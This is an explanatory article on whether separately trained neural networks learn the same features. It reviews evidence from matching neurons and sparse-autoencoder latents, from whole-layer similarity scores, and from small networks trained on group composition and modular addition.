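# Do well-trained neural networks learn the same features?

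## What it means for two networks to share a feature

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained separately on similar tasks develop the same features and circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, as a programmer might recover a program's logic from its compiled code. If the hypothesis is true, a discovery about one network also applies to others trained on similar tasks. Testing it requires agreeing on what a feature is and when two networks have the same one, and both questions are harder than they seem.

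A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed non-linear function, and outputs one number, its activation for that input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the other random choices in a training run, so two runs with identical code and data but different seeds end with different weights. Comparing those weights directly doesn't show whether the networks learned the same features, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Neuron 12 in one network may compute the same thing as neuron 340 in the other, or the other network may have no single neuron that computes it.

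### The claim and its first evidence

The hypothesis in its present form comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay that makes three claims about neural networks. First, the basic units of a network are features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as directions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Second, weights connect features into circuits, which carry out computations. One circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars from windows at the top of a region and wheels at the bottom. Third, analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. *Zoom In* calls all three claims speculative. It models them on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong, and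 says a strong version of an idea is worth stating even at that risk.

The definition uses directions because single neurons often don't correspond to single features. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found that some arise when the network takes a clean car detector in one layer and spreads it over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

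Language models raise the same difficulty in another form. Most of them are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a vector called the residual stream, and nothing in the design ties a feature to one coordinate of that vector. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few active units from a large set. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, represents one feature. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that were uninterpretable on their own help represent interpretable features.

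*Zoom In* supports universality with two families of features, both from the early layers of image classifiers. Each curve detector responds to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail meets a smooth pattern, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. The high-low frequency detectors are arguably the better evidence because they came as a surprise. Biologists had already found curve detectors in the animal visual cortex, as the follow-up article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes, so people knew to look for them.

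Olah and colleagues showed both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four networks with different designs. They also reported that a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365 images instead of the usual ImageNet.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence that different networks learn the same features "anecdotal", which seems fair. They gave seven arguments that InceptionV1's curve detectors detect curves, including tests on synthetic images and a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduces the neurons' behaviour. The comparison across networks has no such support. Earlier researchers, among them Yixuan Li and colleagues in 2015, had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can detect different features. For example, a detector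 of fur texture and a detector of whole dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues said a proper test would characterise several features, show that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but left open whether early vision was typical.

### Are all good networks alike?

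A stronger version, about whole networks, is that every successful network ends up with roughly the same internal representations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. At the opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which each network's representations are unique and incompatible with any other network's.

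One test joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a single simple layer, usually a linear one, and trained only that layer. If the joined network performs about as well as the original, the upper layers can evidently use what the other network's lower layers compute. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, joining networks that differed only in their random seed raised error by at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the depth of the cut. Joining networks trained with labels to networks that had learned their representations without labels raised error by up to 5 points. Untrained lower layers did much worse, especially when the cut came late, so the joining layer was not just learning the task itself.

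The scenario also implies that better networks learn better versions of the same representations. A network whose upper layers were trained on only 10,000 pictures improved when it was given lower layers trained on 25,000, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as evidence for this. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT put forward in 2024, makes the slightly different claim that as models grow more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between a model trained on images and one trained on text.

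### Four kinds of sameness

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which networks can be alike. Functional universality concerns only behaviour, such as whether two language models predict the same next word. Algorithmic universality concerns the steps between input and output, such as whether transformers trained to sort strings always learn the same sorting procedure. Representational universality concerns the information networks hold, such as whether every language model represents the current position in the text. Implementation universality requires the most detailed match, with individual components doing the same specialised job in each model, such as neurons that respond to French text.

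Evidence for one kind of sameness is often weak evidence for another. Two accurate image classifiers must agree on most images however they work internally, so accuracy alone nearly guarantees functional sameness. Two networks can also hold the same information and compute with it differently. Stitching shows that one network's upper layers can use another's representation after a simple conversion, which is a finding about representation obtained through a functional test. The claim about curve detectors concerns implementation. Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis in terms of the same features and circuits, so it needs evidence about implementation, or at least about algorithms.

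What differs between the networks also matters. Gurnee and colleagues list changes to the model (seed, size, architecture), the data (amount, order, kind) and the training procedure. They varied the seed because they assumed this was the smallest change, so larger changes should produce at least roughly as much difference. *Zoom In* had earlier compared networks with different architectures and sometimes different data. A couple of hand-picked features passed this harder test, but that does not show what share of all features would.

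### Similar geometry, different neurons

A small example shows how far apart these notions can be. Suppose a layer of network A has two neurons whose activations, x and y, vary independently from input to input, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Say x tracks fur and y tracks wheels. The corresponding layer of network B also has two neurons, with activations

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

Network B's layer is A's layer rotated by 45 degrees and reflected. The distance between any two inputs is the same in both layers, since the squared differences in u and v add up to the same total as the squared differences in x and y. The linear map x = (u + v)/√2, y = (u − v)/√2 converts one layer into the other without loss, so stitching would succeed perfectly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the dominant score for comparing whole layers, would be exactly 1, the highest possible score. In its linear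 form, CKA divides the squared size of the covariance between the layers by the product of the sizes of each layer's own covariance, which here gives 2/(√2 × √2) = 1.

No neuron in B matches a neuron in A. The correlation between x and u is 1/√2, about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, but the one between y and v is negative. Each neuron in B shares half its variance with the fur neuron and half with the wheel neuron, so u, which rises with either, looks polysemantic. In a larger network, where each neuron in B is an even mixture of 1,024 independent neurons in A, every correlation can shrink to 1/32 in size, about 0.03, while the distances still agree exactly.

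The two networks share the fur feature if a feature is a direction, because fur lies along u + v in network B, but not if a feature is a neuron. The geometry doesn't help find that direction, and the layers would match just as perfectly if neither x nor y meant anything. Two layers can therefore have a high similarity score without sharing any neurons, and the score doesn't identify any feature they share.

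### What whole-layer scores measure

The similarity scores are less reliable than they looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the scores rise with the size of the networks even when there is no similarity to detect. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place, Maria Brbić says they began by asking why a metric should find any similarity between two random models that have never seen data.

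Two networks can score as similar by chance, partly because of their width and partly because of their depth. When layers have many neurons and are compared on a limited number of inputs, chance correlations add up. For two layers of d neurons each that contain only independent noise, measured on n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is one half when there are as many neurons as inputs. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best match will be by chance.

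Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling how the two models' inputs were paired, so that a picture no longer lined up with its own caption. They repeated the comparison many times this way, including the search for the best layer. They then rescaled the scores so that the level only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues then revisited the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was weaker, at 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. They present this as an absence of good evidence for global convergence, not as proof against it. The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85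 for a different kind of measure, which lists the ten nearest inputs to each input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Chance overlap on this measure is about 1% however wide the layers are.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the convergence is only local. For each model separately, they connect all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that both models share. This global measure also kept its upward trend after the correction. The trend flattened when they required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. Their evidence suggests that models increasingly agree on which inputs belong together, both near and far, but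 agree much less on how far apart they are. This seems the better reading, but it doesn't help settle whether the models share features, because the rotation above preserves every link as well as every nearest neighbour.

### What depends on the answer

If universality holds in its strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a similar table of circuits that software could consult automatically when interpreting a new model. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note that much of the field's most detailed work is on small networks, because people can take those apart by hand. If universality holds, they reason, findings from this work could transfer to the large models in use.

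If the hypothesis fails, researchers may spend months studying one model's circuits by hand and learn little about its successor. Chughtai and colleagues would then shift effort to automated techniques that can interpret the models of real interest directly. Gurnee and colleagues also favour scalable methods, aimed at a few high-level representations worth monitoring. Olah and colleagues' fallback was to study a handful of models especially important to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

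Networks can also be alike only in part. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same specific features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share only the underlying principles. If universality is weak, some lessons might transfer between models while researchers learn others afresh for each one. Gurnee and colleagues argue that even in that case, the features that do recur are likely to be more fundamental, and that interpretability researchers should study them first.

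## Matching neurons and sparse features one to one

The most direct way to test strong universality is to look for each unit's counterpart in another network. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activations. They score the similarity of every pair of units, one from each network, then pair the units off and count the pairs that score above a threshold. The usual score is the correlation between the two units' activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron can match another whose outputs are always ten times larger.

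### Four image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran an early version of this test in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks on ImageNet with nearly the same design as AlexNet, changing only the random seed between them. Each network classified about 59% of the validation images correctly. They compared the networks' five convolutional layers, in which each unit applies one small filter across the whole image.

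Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. One method gave each unit its most correlated partner in the other network, even if several units shared a partner. The other allowed only one-to-one pairs and chose the set with the highest total correlation. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated, possibly because networks have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

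In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Some first-layer units had nearly perfect counterparts, while the best correlations for the worst-matched units were about 0.3. Mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, produced similar matches.

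A unit that matches no single unit in the other network may still be a mixture of a few units there. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear maps to predict one network's units from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 available units to predict each unit. In the second, it used an average of 2.5 of 256 and was nearly as accurate as a map trained without the penalty. In the three higher layers, which had the fewest one-to-one matches, even maps without the penalty predicted poorly, for reasons Li and colleagues did not fully understand. The test therefore reveals least about these layers.

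Li and colleagues concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific basis vectors that span them. A small group of units in one network covers the same set of directions as a small group in the other, but the individual units point different ways within it. This is the same kind of mixing as in the rotated layer from the previous section, but it involves a few neurons at a time instead of the whole layer.

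### A baseline for chance matches

As with whole-layer scores, the best of many candidates will match fairly well by chance, so a cutoff of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in their study of GPT-2 language models. They ran five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies required almost 10 billion correlations.

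For each neuron i in the first model, they calculated an excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over the other models m of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j)]

Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m, and the first maximum selects the best match in that model. The second term, ρ̄(i, j), is the same calculation after a random matrix scrambles each layer of model m. The matrix is approximately a rotation, so each unit in the scrambled layer is a random mixture of all the original neurons.

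The scrambled layer is a good baseline because it has as many candidates as the original layer and, like the rotated layer in the earlier example, lacks only the original neurons. If individual neurons were no more meaningful than other directions, the best match for neuron i in the scrambled layer would be equally good, and the neuron's excess would be near zero.

A hypothetical neuron might have best matches in the other four models with correlations of 0.85, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.78, which average 0.81. In the scrambled versions, its best matches might have correlations of 0.24, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.21, which average 0.22. The excess is 0.81 − 0.22 = 0.59. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, so this one would qualify. A neuron with an average best match of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.30 would not, because its excess is 0.40, although 0.70 is well above the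 cutoff that Li and colleagues used.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size from another family. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but left the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, since the two small models had very different shares.

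These percentages also depend heavily on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-2 small, found that 5.7% of neurons passed at 0.5, but 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The evidence seems more solid that the neurons that pass do so consistently across models. For those in GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar of the other four models than in the least similar. Their best matches also tended to be at a similar depth.

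In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) studied both how few neurons match between image classifiers and whether a network's choice of neurons matters. They randomly rotated a trained network's layers one after another, freezing each rotated layer and retraining the layers above it. The later layers could not compensate for the rotations, and error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. A network therefore can't use just any set of directions as its neurons.

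Yet networks with different seeds learned different sets of neurons. Making a network up to 32 times wider barely changed how well its neurons matched those of a second network. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two with random weights. Many different sets of neurons apparently work well, and the seed helps determine which one a network learns.

### What universal neurons respond to

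Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families, using several hundred automated tests and manual inspection. The most common kind responds to one particular word or piece of a word, and sits mostly in the first two layers. A subgroup covering 18 of the 26 letters responds to single letters and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with them. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, or to the current token's position in the text. Some track grammar, such as negation, plurals and verb forms. Others respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Japan or non-English text.

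Universal neurons are usually silent but occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons usually follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

The test probably favours neurons with a single meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to commas, Japanese place names and dates. Another network would need a neuron that combines the same three things to match it closely, and there is no obvious reason to expect one. A neuron that responds only to commas is easier to match, because the other network only needs to have a comma neuron too. Looking for universal neurons is therefore a useful way to find interpretable ones, but a low count of them is weak evidence that networks represent different things, since the networks may have the same features and combine them differently in their neurons.

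One of Gurnee and colleagues' results supports this reading. They used neurons' weights to study how the neurons affect the model's output, without matching neurons between networks. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower the probability of such a set. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the network's halfway point, and neurons that lower them predominate near the final layer. The networks share this layout even though almost 99% of their neurons have no close counterpart.

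Nandan and colleagues examined when universal neurons appear during training. In GPT-2 small, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.6% after 200,000 and 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and this share exceeded 90% in the last two layers. Most of the universal neurons had therefore formed within the first quarter of training. The study used 5 million tokens, a twentieth of what Gurnee and colleagues used.

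Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, which makes sense if the neurons there identify the current word, since everything later depends on it. As a control, they zeroed all the non-universal neurons and report little effect. This would mean that the model hardly needs about 94% of its neurons, which is harder to accept. Until someone replicates the control, the experiment is better evidence that universal neurons matter than that the model can do without the rest.

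### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Gurnee and colleagues saw their low counts as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Studies of vision models that use broader dimensions find more in common between networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that most dimensions were specific to one network, but a small set recurred across seeds, architectures and training tasks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) matched 8,100 dimensions from 162 models and found that people could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

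Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to separate the features that neurons mix together, so their latents are the obvious alternative to neurons in language models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran two different language models on the same text and paired each latent in one with the most correlated latent in the other. Both models had to split text into tokens the same way so that their activations would line up.

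Lan and colleagues then dropped latents that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs whose latents shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. They also dropped cases in which several latents had the same partner. These filters typically left about 20% of the pairs, with a range of roughly 10–30%.

Lan and colleagues then measured whether the surviving latents had a similar arrangement in the two models. Each latent has a direction in its own model's activation space, but the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, so the directions can't be compared directly. They instead used a score called SVCCA, which finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired latents, then averages those correlations. The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of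 the larger Gemma-2-9B. Randomly re-pairing the latents lowered it to 0.009.

Some groups of related latents also matched well. In two small Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Latents for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but 0.39 in two Gemma models, which was not clearly better than chance.

This is good evidence that different models arrange some of their features in similar ways, but not that they have the same set of features. The 20% can't be read as the share of features that are universal, because the filters removed some pairs only for responding to punctuation. The similarity scores also describe only the pairs that passed the filters. Even for those pairs, the agreement was looser than the score of 0.70 suggests. On a second measure, of whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other,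 the same two Gemma layers scored only 0.195.

### Two autoencoders, one model

Any comparison of this kind assumes that an SAE finds the features in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same training data in the same order and changed only the SAEs' seeds.

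Because both SAEs described the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions instead of activations. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does. They found the best one-to-one matching for each kind of direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

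Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs on Pythia-160M only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

This instability comes from training the SAEs, because there was only one network. If two SAEs trained on one model share 42% of their latents, then a 42% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models would not be evidence that the models differ. A low overlap between models means little unless researchers also report the overlap between repeated SAE training runs on each model.

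Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that description as accurate, but the other SAE had no similar latent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### What stays the same between runs

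The degree of instability depends on the measure and on the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (4 or fewer).

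About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, with the rest in between. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of being found in another run, which is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Part of the gap presumably comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, and part from their larger SAEs, since they found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows.

The type of SAE also affects how many latents are unstable. Both studies mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. An older type, which penalises the total activation, had almost no unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, but reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

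Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did far more damage. Unstable latents also fired less often, and their automatic descriptions were more often about surface details such as capital letters or fragments of words. If this holds in other models, the features that one SAE finds and another misses are mostly minor ones.

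Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents reflect something real. Individually, these latents rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the main directions they spanned in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents of a second nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. In an artificial example, they created 80 features that pointed in varied directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because there are many ways to divide up a plane.

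Li and colleagues had found much the same with neurons in 2015, when they saw groups recur while their members changed. In GPT-2, though, the shared region is much larger than the plane in the artificial example. The unstable latents effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

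When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automated tests still rated many latents as highly interpretable. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a latent represents something the model learned, and reappearance across runs is better evidence.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing SAEs at the level of single latents, groups of latents and whole sets. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids matching separate SAEs by training one set of latents for several language models.

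## Small networks whose algorithm can be read in full

When researchers match neurons or SAE latents between two networks, they have no list of the features either network should have, so a mismatch may only mean that the method missed some features. For certain small mathematical tasks, the mathematics supplies a list of candidate features in advance, so researchers can check which ones each network learned.

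### Groups and their matrices

The tasks come from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. One example is clock arithmetic, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Another is S5, the group of all 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in clock arithmetic.

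A network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their combination, ab. Researchers train it on part of the table of all combinations and test it on the rest. The network typically memorises the training examples quickly but starts to get the others right only much later. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. This is a narrower meaning than the word has had so far. Irreducible representations can't be broken down into smaller ones, and every finite group has finitely many of them. For clock arithmetic modulo n, most are rotations, and the one with frequency f assigns to the number k a rotation by 360° × fk/n. S5 has six besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. The smallest of the six, called sign, uses single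 numbers, and the others use matrices with four, five or six rows.

### One algorithm, different features

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements in three steps. The network first converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ. It then multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab). Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

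Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. When c = ab, abc⁻¹ gives the identity matrix, which has the largest trace, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

For example, 2 + 4 modulo 5 is 1. At frequency 1, each number k becomes a rotation by 72k degrees. The inputs become rotations by 144° and 288°, and together they make a rotation by 432°, which is the same as 72°. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the score for answer c is 2 cos(72° × (1 − c)). At frequency 2, every angle doubles, and the score is 2 cos(144° × (1 − c)).

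| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both added | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both frequencies give the answer 1, but their scores for the wrong answers show that they use different features. Two networks could each use a different one of these frequencies and still always give the same answer. A network can also use both, which increases the correct answer's lead from 1.38 to 5.

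Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network trained on S5. Two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for all of its input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the inputs) and for 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. Deleting the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons ruined the network's performance, while deleting the part of the scores that the algorithm did not explain made no difference.

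They then repeated the analysis on seven groups, training a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer, with four seeds for each combination of group and architecture. They also trained the simpler network on S5 with 50 seeds. The same algorithm fitted all the networks, but the representations they learned varied. On S5, networks most often learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more. The other four-dimensional representation, sign-standard, and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Networks consistently learned sign first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of dimension. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks despite having more parameters.

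Chughtai and colleagues concluded that this supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. All the networks use circuits from the same family, but the random seed affects which ones each network learns, so taking apart one S5 network doesn't show exactly which circuits another will contain.

A later proof helps explain the variation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs, trained on the complete table. For any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. In groups where order doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, this is the representation that happened to be strongest in the neuron at the start, and the others fade exponentially. The proof doesn't directly cover the networks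 that Chughtai and colleagues trained, which are somewhat different.

### Matrices or cosets?

The conclusion about universality assumes that the networks really use the three-step algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six objects, and found circuits built on cosets instead.

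A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. Every shuffle takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and two even shuffles combine into another even one, so the even shuffles form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. The cosets of the even shuffles are the even shuffles themselves and the odd shuffles.

Suppose a neuron receives +1 from the left input if that shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse from the right input. The two contributions cancel if both shuffles are even or both are odd. They add up to 2 if only the right shuffle is odd, and to −2 if only the left one is. The neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, so it fires in only one of the two cases where the combined shuffle is odd. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in the other. Every network that Stander and colleagues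 trained had at least two neurons for telling odd shuffles from even ones.

Knowing whether the answer is odd or even eliminates only half of the 120 shuffles. Other neurons use smaller subgroups, such as the 24 shuffles that leave one particular object in place. The contributions to such a neuron cancel when the combined shuffle puts a certain object in a certain position. Signals about all 25 pairings of object and position are enough to identify any shuffle.

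More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of those hardly varied within a coset. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also showed that a coset circuit would produce much of the same evidence as the three-step algorithm. For instance, counting the cosets that ab and c share gives scores that correlate with the traces.

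*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examined another 100 networks trained on S5 and found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly, but neither explains how the neurons work together.

In their own account, the standard representation corresponds to five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each object. The matrix for a shuffle rearranges the arrows the same way the shuffle rearranges the objects. Each neuron uses one arrow for the left input and one for the right, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Shuffles that send an object to the same place also send its arrow to the same place, which is why neurons are constant on cosets.

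This explains the multiplication step, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. It also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than sign-standard, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of arrows for sign-standard has 10 members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons, and the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed had only 128 in its hidden layer. The coset account leaves too much undetermined, because many choices of weights would make a neuron's inputs cancel on the right coset, but only some of them would produce correct answers. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation.

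Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculates how far the correct answer's score is above the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a good explanation should give a high minimum faster than trying every input.

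The arrow account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out on inspection not to fit the account, for example because they had no neurons for some pairs of arrows. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary, which weakens this result as evidence against the account.

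Stander and colleagues supported their account by altering the networks. For instance, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help a coset circuit because one neuron could then signal both of the odd cases above. This did reduce the networks' error. But Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not have been using cosets and got results in the same direction. The successful proofs are therefore better evidence than the alterations, though only for about half of the networks.

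### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over clock arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and argued that small changes in a network's design lead to different algorithms. The clock algorithm adds angles, as in the mod 5 example, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, the mechanism that controls how much it draws on each part of its input.

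The pizza algorithm places numbers on the same circle but averages the two points. In the mod 5 example, 2 and 4 are at 144° and 288°, and their midpoint is at 216°. Doubling that angle gives 432°, or 72°, which is the position of 1. But the midpoint is only 0.31 from the centre, while for 3 + 3, which has the same answer, the midpoint is on the circle, at distance 1. A pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a higher score when the inputs are closer together on the circle, while a clock network's scores should not depend on that distance.

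Zhong and colleagues found that networks with constant attention followed the pizza pattern, while those with ordinary attention followed the clock pattern. The transition between the two was fairly sharp, and where it occurred depended on the network's width. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not analyse in detail.

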